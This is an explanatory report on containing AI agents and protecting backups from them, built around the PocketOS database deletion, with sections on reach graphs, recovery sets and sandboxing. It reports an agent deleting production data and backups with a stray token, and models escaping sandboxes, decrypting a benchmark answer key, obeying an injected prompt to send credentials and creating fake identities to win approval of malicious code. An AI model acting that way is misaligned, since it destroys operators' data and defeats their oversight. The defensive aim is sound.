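# Containing Autonomous AI Systems and Recovering from Them: Isolated Execution and Out-of-Reach Backups

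## Why an AI agent needs both limits and a way back

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls other online services to carry out a task. To do this, it needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to another system that a request has permission. An agent with credentials can do damage, so an organisation needs both containment and recovery. Containment uses controls outside the AI system to limit what the agent can do, whatever it tries. Recovery restores a clean state, meaning data, software, credentials and models that predate or exclude the harmful changes. System administrators developed most of these methods before AI agents existed, to deal with failing disks, intruders and ransomware, which is malicious software that locks an organisation's data so that attackers can demand payment for its return.

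### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers never use, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. The volume held the production data that paying customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, which Railway kept inside the same volume.

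The agent could do this because it had found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it also allowed storage to be deleted.

The request went to Railway's control plane, the interface through which customers create, change and delete infrastructure. The agent removed the disk that held the database without opening the database or erasing individual records. Access to the control plane is more dangerous than write access to a database, because someone who has it can remove the database, the machine it runs on and the backups in a few requests.

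In security engineering, a component's blast radius is everything it could damage, change or disclose if it failed or turned hostile. The blast radius of an agent in staging is supposed to be limited to a test copy, but at PocketOS it included the production data and the backups. Crane said of the backups, "You have a copy in the same blast radius as the original."

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within those three months were missing from the PocketOS database, although Stripe, the payment company, still billed them.

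Administrators plan for this kind of loss with two numbers. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that an organisation accepts losing. The recovery time objective is the longest it accepts being without the system. A backup is a copy from which someone can rebuild the system after the original is gone. How often a company makes backups determines the recovery point it can hope for, but only in failures that the backups survive. Railway lets customers schedule copies daily, weekly or monthly, according to its instructions page, *Backups*. The daily copies were stored in the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. A customer who could reasonably have expected to lose at most a day's work would instead lose all work since the latest surviving copy.

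### Where the accounts differ

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though some reports get the date wrong. Crane published his post on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday"; he also mentioned a Friday afternoon and referred to 23 April as the day before. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* both give 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Sunday as the day after the incident. Both errors probably come from the date of the post.

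Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours, but Crane used that figure for the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, on old records with large gaps. PocketOS was therefore completely down for less than 30 hours, although the disruption lasted longer. Leib dates the recovery of the missing data to Sunday, while Farrant says that Crane confirmed it on Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April, also a Monday. Time zones may account for the difference.

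Crane believed the backups were gone, but Railway disagreed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate offsite disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, so a good copy had existed all along. Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion but still went about two days without the data. Nearly all of the recovery time was spent getting the right person to act rather than moving data.

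PocketOS did not have a sound backup. Its rescue depended more on luck than on planning, because the customer could not see, test or demand as of right the copy that Railway held. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same interface and asked for any available restore point. An employee answered in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such a deletion is immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS rescue, a different customer, who had wiped data inside a running database, asked for the same help. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two scenarios were very different: PocketOS had lost a whole volume, an infrastructure-level event, and Railway held a snapshot (a saved copy of a disk at one moment) for such cases.

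Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, and that this one had the widest scope available. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Both have a point. A project token would have limited the damage, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works. Crane wanted one restricted in what it could do, so that a token for editing domains could not delete disks.

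Nobody disputes that a volume deleted through Railway's programming interface was gone at once, while a person who deleted one through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane admitting one mistake of his own, which was that PocketOS had a production key on its computer.

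Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent reproached itself and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause because, as Live Science points out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and an angry question tends to produce an apology. The layout of tokens and volumes explains how the damage became possible, whether or not the agent's account is accurate.

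### Error, hijacking and misbehaviour

Based on what is publicly known, the PocketOS incident was an error. No account mentions an attacker, and nothing suggests the agent had any aim beyond finishing the staging job. It was not the only such incident. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported from Russia in July that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of the data.

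An agent can also be hijacked. In an attack usually called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, a shared document or a tool's output, and the agent carries them out with its owner's credentials. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The owner can also pass on an attacker's instructions unknowingly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to run a harmless-looking prompt that contained, among ordinary setup steps, a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

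An agent can also misbehave by itself, pursuing a goal or choosing a method that neither its operator nor an attacker gave it. Anthropic reports that its models have broken out of a sandbox (an environment that restricts a program's access to files, network and the host machine) to finish a task, have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and in one case recognised the benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key. These models were overeager rather than hostile, and making models more capable may not fix the problem. Anthropic thinks better models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A subverted AI system is one that acts against its operator's interests, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it misbehaves by itself.

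Anthropic groups the risks slightly differently, into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside, which puts an honest mistake in the same category as an unwanted goal. It helps to keep those two separate when designing backups, for a reason explained below.

The cause of a harmful request hardly matters to someone designing limits, because a limit outside the agent acts on the request regardless of the reason behind it. A storage service that refuses deletions from a given token does so whether the agent is confused, following a stranger's instructions or pursuing some purpose of its own. Anthropic similarly argues that credentials cannot leak from the agent's environment if they never enter it, no matter who or what tries to extract them.

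Defences that work on the model or on its supervisor lack this property, and all of them sometimes fail. PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unasked. Anthropic's automatic check for overeager actions catches roughly 83% of them before they run. On one benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker gets 100 attempts and can adapt between them. Anthropic also found that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each request the more they saw. These measures are well worth having, but they change what an agent tends to do without limiting what it is able to do.

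How backups need to be protected depends on why an agent causes harm. An agent that makes a mistake will destroy a backup only if the mistake happens to affect it. To guard against error alone, PocketOS could have simply moved its copies to another volume under another account. An agent with an unwanted goal would have a reason to seek out the copies, because restoring a clean state would reverse whatever it had done in pursuit of that goal. It would often have the means, too, since coding agents ordinarily read the configuration files and operating notes that record where the backups are. A hijacked agent may do the same on behalf of an extortionist, whose business depends on victims being unable to restore their data.

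None of Anthropic's three examples involved backups, and the agent at PocketOS did not hunt for them, so assuming that an agent may do so is a precaution. It is justified because preparing for such an agent and never meeting one wastes only the money spent on a separate account and some write-once retention (storage that refuses to delete a copy before a set date), while meeting one unprepared leaves an organisation with nothing to restore from. Backups therefore cannot depend on a secret location and have to survive an agent that knows exactly where they are.

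### Likelihood and damage

Risk assessments commonly multiply the likelihood of a failure by the damage it would do. In an essay about its own agents, Anthropic argues that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing because the models can do more and people give them more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year before the essay.

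An example with invented figures shows how the second trend can outweigh the first. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each week of making a mistake that costs €10,000. The expected loss is €10 a week. Better training then cuts the chance to one in 5,000, so the owner connects the agent to systems where the same mistake would cost €1 million. The expected loss is now €200 a week, twenty times higher than before, even though the agent makes the mistake one-fifth as often.

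Anthropic sells these agents, so its statement that the likelihood of failure has fallen deserves the same caution as any vendor's account of its own product. Even if the failure rate per task falls, failures per year can rise because the agents do many more tasks. The other half of the argument, that damage grows with access, requires little trust, since the same agent with a domains-only token could not have deleted the PocketOS volume. The average loss is also a poor guide for a small company with one database. PocketOS lost three months of records on a Friday afternoon, and would have lost them permanently if Railway had not held another copy.

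Anthropic concludes that the engineering problem is to cap the blast radius, and that a good enough cap makes it reasonable to deploy very capable agents, since not using them has a growing downside. In April 2026 it still held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high. A reader can accept the case for a cap while doubting the case for deployment, because damage is the factor in the risk that an operator can control directly. PocketOS, for example, could have kept its production key off that computer, even though it could not retrain Claude.

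An AI agent needs both containment and backups because neither can replace the other. Containment limits what an agent can damage, but an agent must be able to change something to be of much use. Even inside the virtual machine that Anthropic built for its desktop agent, a compromised Claude could ruin the folder the user had given it access to. Only a copy kept elsewhere can restore what the agent damages there. Backups cannot undo disclosure, however. If the PocketOS agent had sent the customer records to a stranger, Railway's offsite backup would have restored the database, but the stranger would still have the records. Backups also cannot reverse a payment or an email that has already gone out, so harm of this kind has to be prevented.

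### Careless employees, malicious insiders and ransomware

Companies lost databases long before they had AI agents. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), replication across regions did not stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with a third party. The newsletter reissued the article after Google blocked the account of another customer, Railway, on 20 May 2026 and took the company offline. Less than a month earlier, Railway had helped PocketOS recover. These incidents raise the question of how much about an AI agent is new to someone who has to defend a system.

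The PocketOS incident most resembles the work of a careless employee with too many permissions. Abdelwahab thinks the resemblance is limited, because a person knows that production and staging are different even when the interface treats them alike. A person who notices a mistake also stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse by trying to fix the mistake. That is the impression of one hosting company with a reason to deflect blame, and plenty of engineers have made outages worse too. Speed is the firmer difference, since nine seconds leaves no time for second thoughts or for a colleague to object. Agents also appeal to people partly because they can run unattended, so a mistake may well happen when nobody is watching.

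A malicious insider resembles a subverted agent more closely. Both have valid credentials and some knowledge of where things are, and their requests look like ordinary work to the systems that receive them. Railway's interface handled the deletion of the PocketOS volume as it would have handled one from a company's own automated scripts. But insiders are few, they get tired, and fear of dismissal or prison deters most of them. Software does not have these limits. The number of agents may matter even more, because a company can run hundreds of copies of one model at once, all with the same weaknesses. A fraudulent email that fools one employee will usually fail with some of the others, whereas the prompt in Anthropic's exercise worked on Claude 24 times out of 25. An operator should expect copies of an agent to fail together, and should not count one copy as an independent check on another.

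Ransomware already works quickly, at night and across many machines, and its operators look for backups because a victim who can restore has less reason to pay. Defences against ransomware are therefore the best available starting point for defending against AI agents, but an agent can be harder to detect for two reasons. Ransomware operators have to break in and then acquire privileges, and defenders have a chance to detect each step, whereas an agent starts inside with the privileges its owner gave it. Ransomware operators also have to reveal the attack eventually to collect a ransom. A subverted agent has no need to reveal itself, so it could alter records or plant a change in the software and keep working while each night's backup overwrote an older good copy with the altered version.

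## Mapping what the agent can reach and what a restore needs

An operator who wants to keep backups away from an agent has to find out what the agent can affect and what a restore would require. Both tend to include more than people expect. The founder of PocketOS, for example, discovered that his token allowed more than he had thought.

The most reliable way to list what the agent can affect is to draw a graph. Its nodes are the people who work with the agent and resources such as machines, databases, accounts, configuration files and credentials. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can affect B. The agent's reach is every node you can get to by starting at the agent and following any number of arrows.

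Researchers have proposed similar definitions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a graph in which an arrow means permission to access or influence something, and the agent is a node with its own arrows. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, cites work that measures the scope of an attack as all the resources a subject can access in such a graph. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, stops earlier, at the point where the agent would need a new authorisation decision. This boundary is sensible for everyday work, but it relies on whoever makes the decision to refuse harmful requests. A map meant to protect backups should also trace what the agent could reach through the people who approve its requests.

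The procedure is short:

1. Start from the running agent and list every credential, file, network address and tool available to it.
2. Draw an arrow to everything the agent can change with them.
3. At each new node, ask what someone who controlled it could affect next, and draw those arrows too.
4. Repeat until a round adds no new nodes.
5. Mark everything that a restore would need, and look for paths from the agent to it.

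Jarmak recommends inspecting the running process because an architecture diagram shows only what its designers intended. People also tend to stop tracing access paths too early. In *AWSHound* (2026), the security company SpecterOps describes a demonstration organisation it built in Amazon Web Services (AWS), where a user in the development account could get through staging and production to the account that manages the whole organisation. Each step had a restriction that looked reasonable by itself. SpecterOps built the path deliberately but says it has seen every step in practice.

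### Six kinds of arrow

If the agent can read a file that contains a password, it controls whatever the password opens, so a permission that looks read-only may give it control of other systems. Datadog Security Labs notes in *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) that permission to list a company's cloud functions often exposes credentials that developers left in the settings. Backup software needs credentials too. In *Offline backups in an online world*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to let as few devices as possible write to cloud backups, and to leave no valid credentials on those devices while the storage is not in use. An agent that works on one of those devices can reach the backups.

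A network path lets the agent reach any service that accepts its requests, and the arrow on the map should cover everything that service can do. Anthropic once approved traffic to its own domain without considering that the domain accepted file uploads to anyone's account. It now suggests treating approval of a domain as permission to use every function available through it.

If an agent can change settings, the graph needs an arrow from the agent to whatever those settings protect. An agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to shorten its retention period or edit the policy that forbids deletion. It may also be able to take on a backup administrator's role, or ask a service with more permissions to act for it, as Jarmak points out. Some arrows depend on several permissions held together. SpecterOps gives an example of three AWS permissions that make someone an administrator only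 when combined, and its software draws one arrow for the set. Someone drawing the graph by hand also needs to consider the agent's permissions together.

Shared storage creates an arrow whenever the agent writes something that another process, which may be the same agent on a later day, reads and acts on. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's persistent memory or working folder loads every time the agent starts.

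Coding agents produce output for other programs to run. A deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests and installs new software, runs the agent's code with the pipeline's own permissions, which are usually broader than the agent's. Configuration files can have the same effect. Anthropic's coding tool ran commands from a project's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the folder, until Anthropic changed the order.

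The map should include an arrow for anyone who might merge the agent's code, run a command it suggests or grant a permission it asks for. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Review is still worth having because it stops some harmful requests, but the arrow should stay on the map as long as a reviewer might approve one. Other agents that the agent can communicate with should have arrows too. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried about a company's agent talking to a third party's agent, which may have access to further parties that nobody authorised.

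### The recovery set

The other list, the recovery set, contains whatever people would need in order to rebuild if everything the agent can reach were gone or could not be trusted. Copies of the data are only part of it.

| Element | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Data copies | There is nothing to restore. |
| Decryption keys | The copies exist, but nobody can read them. |
| Administrator identities | Nobody can sign in to fetch the copies or create new machines. |
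| Trusted system images and source code | The team rebuilds on software that the agent may have changed. |
| Infrastructure definitions (files that describe machines, networks and permissions) | The team has to recreate the set-up from memory. |
| Logs | Nobody can tell when the harmful changes began, or which copy predates them. |
| Written instructions | The restore depends on who happens to be available. |
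| A communication channel the agent cannot read | The agent can follow the response and work around it. |

The keys and identities are easy to overlook because they are not backups. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* points out that an attacker can block a restore without touching the data, by deleting the encryption key or disabling every account with access. It recommends agreeing on a way into the backup service that works even when all of the company's own systems are down, such as a separate account and device.

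The choice of channel matters because many agents read staff conversations. When Anthropic's researchers posted the malicious prompt from their internal exercise in Slack, the company's chat system, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A team that discusses how to shut down an agent in a channel the agent reads would reveal the plan to it.

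AI systems have additional parts to restore. An organisation that trains or adapts a model needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. Agents also depend on system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every task, and on tool settings, which determine what tools the agent has and what they may do. Restoring the wrong tool settings would change what the agent can reach, so these settings deserve as much care as the code. Many agents also have persistent memory (notes carried from one session to the next) and retrieval indexes (searchable stores of documents that the agent consults). A team can usually rebuild a lost index if the documents survive, but it cannot recompute lost memory.

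A large provider that hosts an agent may not back up this state. Microsoft's *Agent Service disaster recovery* warns customers of its Foundry platform that the standard version of the service does not create backups or restore to an earlier point in time. Deleted conversations cannot be recovered, and the document tells customers to plan for the possibility of losing all conversations and uploaded files. Microsoft advises them to keep agent definitions, knowledge files and tool connections in source control. Agents rebuilt from these copies receive new identifiers, so customers must update every program that calls them, according to Microsoft's *Agent Service platform disaster recovery*.

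A customer cannot restore a hosted model. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the IDC analyst Johnny Yu recommends preparing a second model to switch to, although customers cannot simply move a conversation in progress to it. He also thinks AI usually speeds up a business rather than being a core component of it, so most companies should restore their other critical services first.

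### The design condition

The agent must not be able to delete, alter or lock people out of anything in the recovery set *S*, through any chain of arrows. If *W* is everything the agent could affect in one of those ways, the requirement is *W* ∩ *S* = ∅.

This condition applies to the copies kept for recovery, not to the working originals. An agent that maintains code has to be able to change the repository, so the recovery set needs a separate copy of the source. The condition also allows the agent to influence future backups, which is unavoidable while it can change the database. Tonight's copy will contain whatever the agent altered today, but the copies from earlier nights must stay unchanged.

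If a store keeps a fixed number of backups, anyone who can trigger many backups in a row can push out the good ones. In the graph, permission to add copies to such a store therefore counts as permission to delete them. To prevent this, the NCSC recommends keeping each backup for a fixed period.

Jarmak proposes nearly the same rule, that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace recovery material or shorten its retention. She acknowledges that she has little evidence. Her direct support is two practitioners' accounts, one of which describes the Railway deletion, and these cannot show how often agents destroy backups. Operators can still follow the rule without knowing the frequency, by checking whether any credential available to the agent has these permissions.

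### Read access

Read access needs its own set of arrows, perhaps in another colour, because an agent that can only read a database cannot destroy it but can still disclose its contents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* notes that agents in companies usually run with the permissions of whoever created them. A healthcare governance specialist explained that if someone with access to protected patient data builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, the colleague can get the data by asking the agent.

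However, cutting read access to a minimum can make an agent's decisions worse. One of Jarmak's two accounts covers a year of agent deployments inside a company. Agents with very narrow permissions made decisions with incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes do a lot of damage. She concludes that operators should set read and write access independently. An agent investigating a failed release could then see the logs and the running version without being able to change either.

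The same approach works for most of the recovery set. An agent may usefully see when the last backup finished and whether the last restore test succeeded, but it doesn't need to read the copies, which may contain customer records that the company has since deleted from the live database. The agent must not be able to read any administrator credentials or anything on the emergency communication channel, because it could use any credential it read, and the channel is useful only while the agent cannot follow it.

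### A worked example

An invented company, used as an example here and in later sections, runs a booking service with a 500 GB database, of which about 10 GB changes each day. Its staging and production environments share one cloud account. An AI agent maintains the code and the cloud set-up. The agent works from its own virtual machine and writes to a repository that holds both the source code and the infrastructure definitions. A pipeline tests every change and installs it once an engineer has approved it. The pipeline does all of this with a single deployment role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) that can manage both environments.

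The backups are in a separate cloud account, where a nightly job reads the production database and stores an encrypted copy. The backup account also holds the job's code and the encryption key, and its two administrators sign in with user accounts they use for nothing else. During setup, the team also let the deployment role manage the backup account, so that they could keep the backup settings in the repository with all the other settings.

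| From | To | Kind of arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Repository | Stored credential |
| Agent | Engineer | Person who acts on its request |
| Engineer | Pipeline | Permission to approve installation |
| Repository | Pipeline | Output that another program runs |
| Pipeline | Deployment role | Stored credential |
| Deployment role | Staging and production | Permission to change settings |
| Deployment role | Backup account | Permission to change settings |
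| Backup account | Database copies and their key | Permission to change settings |

The graph contains a path from the agent through the repository, the pipeline, the deployment role and the backup account to the backups. This path is easy to miss on an architecture diagram, because the backups are in another account and the agent has no credentials for it. The engineer's approval does not block the path, because the pipeline tests each change before anyone approves it, and the tests are code that the agent wrote, running with the deployment role's permissions.

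The company should cut the arrow from the deployment role to the backup account, because it would lose only the convenience of keeping its backup settings in the repository. Cutting the arrow from the agent to the repository would also protect the backups, but the agent could no longer do its job. Cutting the one from the pipeline to the deployment role would stop all automatic installation. The backup administrators should remove the deployment role's access in the backup account. In AWS, as SpecterOps explains, a program can take on a role in another account only if both accounts allow it, so nothing the agent changes in the booking account could restore that access.

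The agent can still destroy the production database after this. If it does, and the previous night's backup job ran, that night's copy survives and the company loses at most about a day of changes, roughly 10 GB or 2% of the database. The agent could stop future copies by withdrawing the job's access to production, so the backup account needs an alarm that goes off when a copy fails to arrive.

The company does not yet meet the design condition either, because the only copies of its source code, system images, logs and restore instructions are still within the agent's reach. It needs to copy them to the backup account too. None of this limits disclosure, since the deployment role can still read every customer's bookings.

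### Mistakes in drawing the map

Many maps show the permissions that people meant to grant, but the actual permissions can be broader, as with the PocketOS token, or narrower. SpecterOps describes an AWS deployment role whose policy appears to let it gain administrator permissions. A separate document limits the role's permissions and omits the one it would need, so AWS refuses the request. Someone who read only the policy would map an access path that does not exist. That error would waste some effort, but missing a real path can lead to the loss of the backups.

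Trying an action usually shows whether the agent can perform it. Jarmak recommends attempting a forbidden change with the agent's ordinary identity and checking that the system that enforces the restriction refuses it. If the identity has temporary extra permissions for a particular job, that job should succeed and related destructive actions should still fail. Deletions are best tried on a disposable copy.

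Tokens in files are easy to miss because they don't appear in any list of permissions. The search should include the agent's machine, its environment variables, any folders shared with it, and the history of the repository, where a token can remain after someone removes it from the current version. Each working token goes on the map as a node with its own arrows.

Maps also often omit the identity provider, the service that checks who people are and signs them in to everything else. Whoever administers it can often sign in as anyone. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a criminal group that increasingly attacks cloud systems. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the group moved from victims' local directories into Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, and took over administrator accounts that lacked a second sign-in check. It used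 those accounts to gain control of cloud subscriptions, then stole data and deleted snapshots. If the booking company's backup administrators signed in through an identity provider that the deployment role could configure, removing direct access to the backup account would do little to protect the backups.

The recovery set should also include the identity provider's settings. According to *Backup, difference report, and recovery model in Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery* (2026), Entra automatically backs up supported objects, including users, access policies and agent identities, and administrators can restore them to an earlier state. An operator still has to check who can change those backups.

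### Software that computes the graph

Nobody can map the permissions of a large cloud organisation by hand. AWSHound, which SpecterOps released in August 2026, reads the settings of an AWS organisation, works out which permissions remain after all policies apply, and passes the result to BloodHound, a program that finds paths through large graphs. For one organisation with more than 500 accounts, it produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million arrows in around 15 minutes of processing. SpecterOps also sells a version, and its *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) lists ten AWS services that it covers.

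One alternative, PMapper, focuses on paths between users and roles. Another, Cartography, collects information from more than 30 platforms, which helps when a path leaves AWS. However, SpecterOps notes that it records relationships without working out whether the permissions authorise an action. Prowler's *Attack Paths* describes how users of that security scanner can query a Cartography graph, for instance to find machines exposed to the internet.

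AWSHound has gaps that matter for backups. By default, it leaves out S3, the AWS storage service where many companies keep their backups. It detects access to encryption keys only within a single account, so it would miss an arrow from a production account to a key in a backup account. Its automatic search follows 36 of its 156 kinds of arrow, none of which involve keys, so an operator has to check separately who can change a backup's key. It does not collect network rules, the values of stored secrets, the code of cloud functions or the contents of Kubernetes clusters, which run many companies' software.

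Older programs also miss known routes. Datadog Security Labs catalogued 65 ways to gain extra permissions in AWS and found that 27 of them (42%) were not detected by any of the open-source tools it evaluated. In haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), five scanners found between 7% and 93% of the routes tested. The author wrote the winning scanner and took 25 of the 57 routes from its catalogue, so the ranking means little, but no scanner found every route. According to Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, part of the difficulty is that such programs have to recreate the logic AWS uses to authorise requests, which is impossible in some edge cases. Neither comparison includes AWSHound, which came out later.

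A clean result therefore means only that the program found no path. In the booking company's account, AWSHound could find the arrow from the deployment role to the backup account, but not the arrows from the agent through the repository and pipeline to that role. The operator has to add those by hand and start the search from the deployment role as well as from the agent. The result is also valid only for the settings at the time of the search, so Jarmak advises retesting after any change to a role, permission or tool.

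## Choosing the environment in which the agent runs

The first arrows on the map start at the machine where the agent's commands run, so an operator can remove many of them by choosing that machine well. The booking company gave its agent its own virtual machine. Other agents run directly on a developer's laptop or in an environment that exists for only a few minutes.

These environments differ mainly in how much of the host (the underlying computer) the agent's code can reach. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and network connections for every other program. Programs use system calls to ask the kernel for something, such as opening a file. If the agent's code shares the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel can give the code control of the host.

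The limits have to come from the operating system or from something beneath it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that checks inside the coding tool are not enough because the tool can inspect a command before running it but cannot control the other programs that the command starts.

### Operating-system sandboxes

The lightest kind of isolation runs the agent's commands on the ordinary system with fewer permissions. Linux has several mechanisms for this. Namespaces give a program its own view of files, processes and the network, so it cannot refer to anything outside that view. Seccomp, a system-call filter, makes the kernel refuse any call that is not on a list. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to particular files and network ports. Bubblewrap is a small tool that builds a sandbox from such parts,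 and Seatbelt is the equivalent built into macOS. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), about an open-source sandbox that relies on Landlock and Seatbelt, notes that the restrictions last for the life of the process. OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that every program the process starts inherits them.

The agent's code still shares the host's kernel and usually most of its files. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the coding agent Codex can by default write only inside the project folder and has no network access, but it can read almost anything the user can. Compilers and build tools need libraries from all over the machine, so stricter limits on reading would break ordinary work. With this access, the agent may also read configuration files that contain keys.

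An operating-system sandbox fails if the kernel has a flaw, if the policy permits too much, or if a program outside the sandbox relies on something the agent wrote inside it. OpenAI gives the example of a software package that the agent alters and the user's editor later runs. NVIDIA therefore insists on blocking connections to arbitrary network addresses, writes outside the project folder, and all writes to the agent's configuration files, even those inside the folder. It also recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel where possible, which an operating-system sandbox cannot provide.

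Lightweight sandboxes are attractive because they start quickly. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a research sandbox for Linux that is meant to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. Agents run many small commands, and *Sandlock* argues that tools designed for deploying services are excessive for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

The main inconvenience is that each operating system needs its own design. Windows had nothing suitable for Codex, so Wiesen built a sandbox. He rejected AppContainer, Windows' native sandbox, because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's needs are not. He thought Windows Sandbox, a throwaway virtual machine, provided much stronger isolation. He rejected it too, because it would not have contained the user's code and tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include it. His first prototype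 tried to block network traffic through settings that a program could ignore. The final version runs commands under separate user accounts whose network traffic the Windows firewall can block, but installing it requires administrator rights.

Some products also add rules about the agent's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox that combines Seatbelt with a policy engine that can, for example, block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a folder of customer data. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that this adds more code to trust, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy.

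### Containers and gVisor

A container packages a program with its own files and libraries, then runs it in namespaces with limits on memory and processor time. From inside it looks like a separate machine, but it shares the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one server with their default settings. In Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, the kernel version visible to code was exactly the host's. A program inside such a container could trigger any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger on the host.

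Containers also fail through careless configuration, such as when an operator shares a host folder that the agent can write to. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that in tests by the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, frontier models escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes but solved none of the kernel-level scenarios.

Someone has to reproduce the agent's working environment inside the container, which takes effort if a developer has spent years customizing their laptop. Agents that build and run their own containers are harder to isolate because they need the Docker daemon, the background program that manages containers. Docker warns that containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon," so it uses small virtual machines for these agents instead.

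gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that answers most of the container's system calls itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry could make only 84 different calls to the host, out of the more than 300 that Linux offers. An attacker would generally need a flaw in the Sentry, followed by one in the part of the host kernel that those calls reach. The inconvenience is compatibility: gVisor does not implement every system call, so some programs that run in Docker fail, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) points out.

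gVisor still depends on the host's kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured this by running one program beside up to seven others that used memory heavily. The program slowed down as neighbours arrived when it ran in an ordinary container or in gVisor, because all of them were competing for the same part of the host's kernel. In a small virtual machine it did not. A slowdown is no security hole, but it shows where two environments touch.

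### Virtual machines and separate hosts

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on virtual hardware provided by a program called a virtual machine monitor. If the agent's code takes over that kernel, it still has to break through the monitor, or the part of the host's kernel that supports virtualisation, to reach the host. The virtual machine and the host also share a physical processor.

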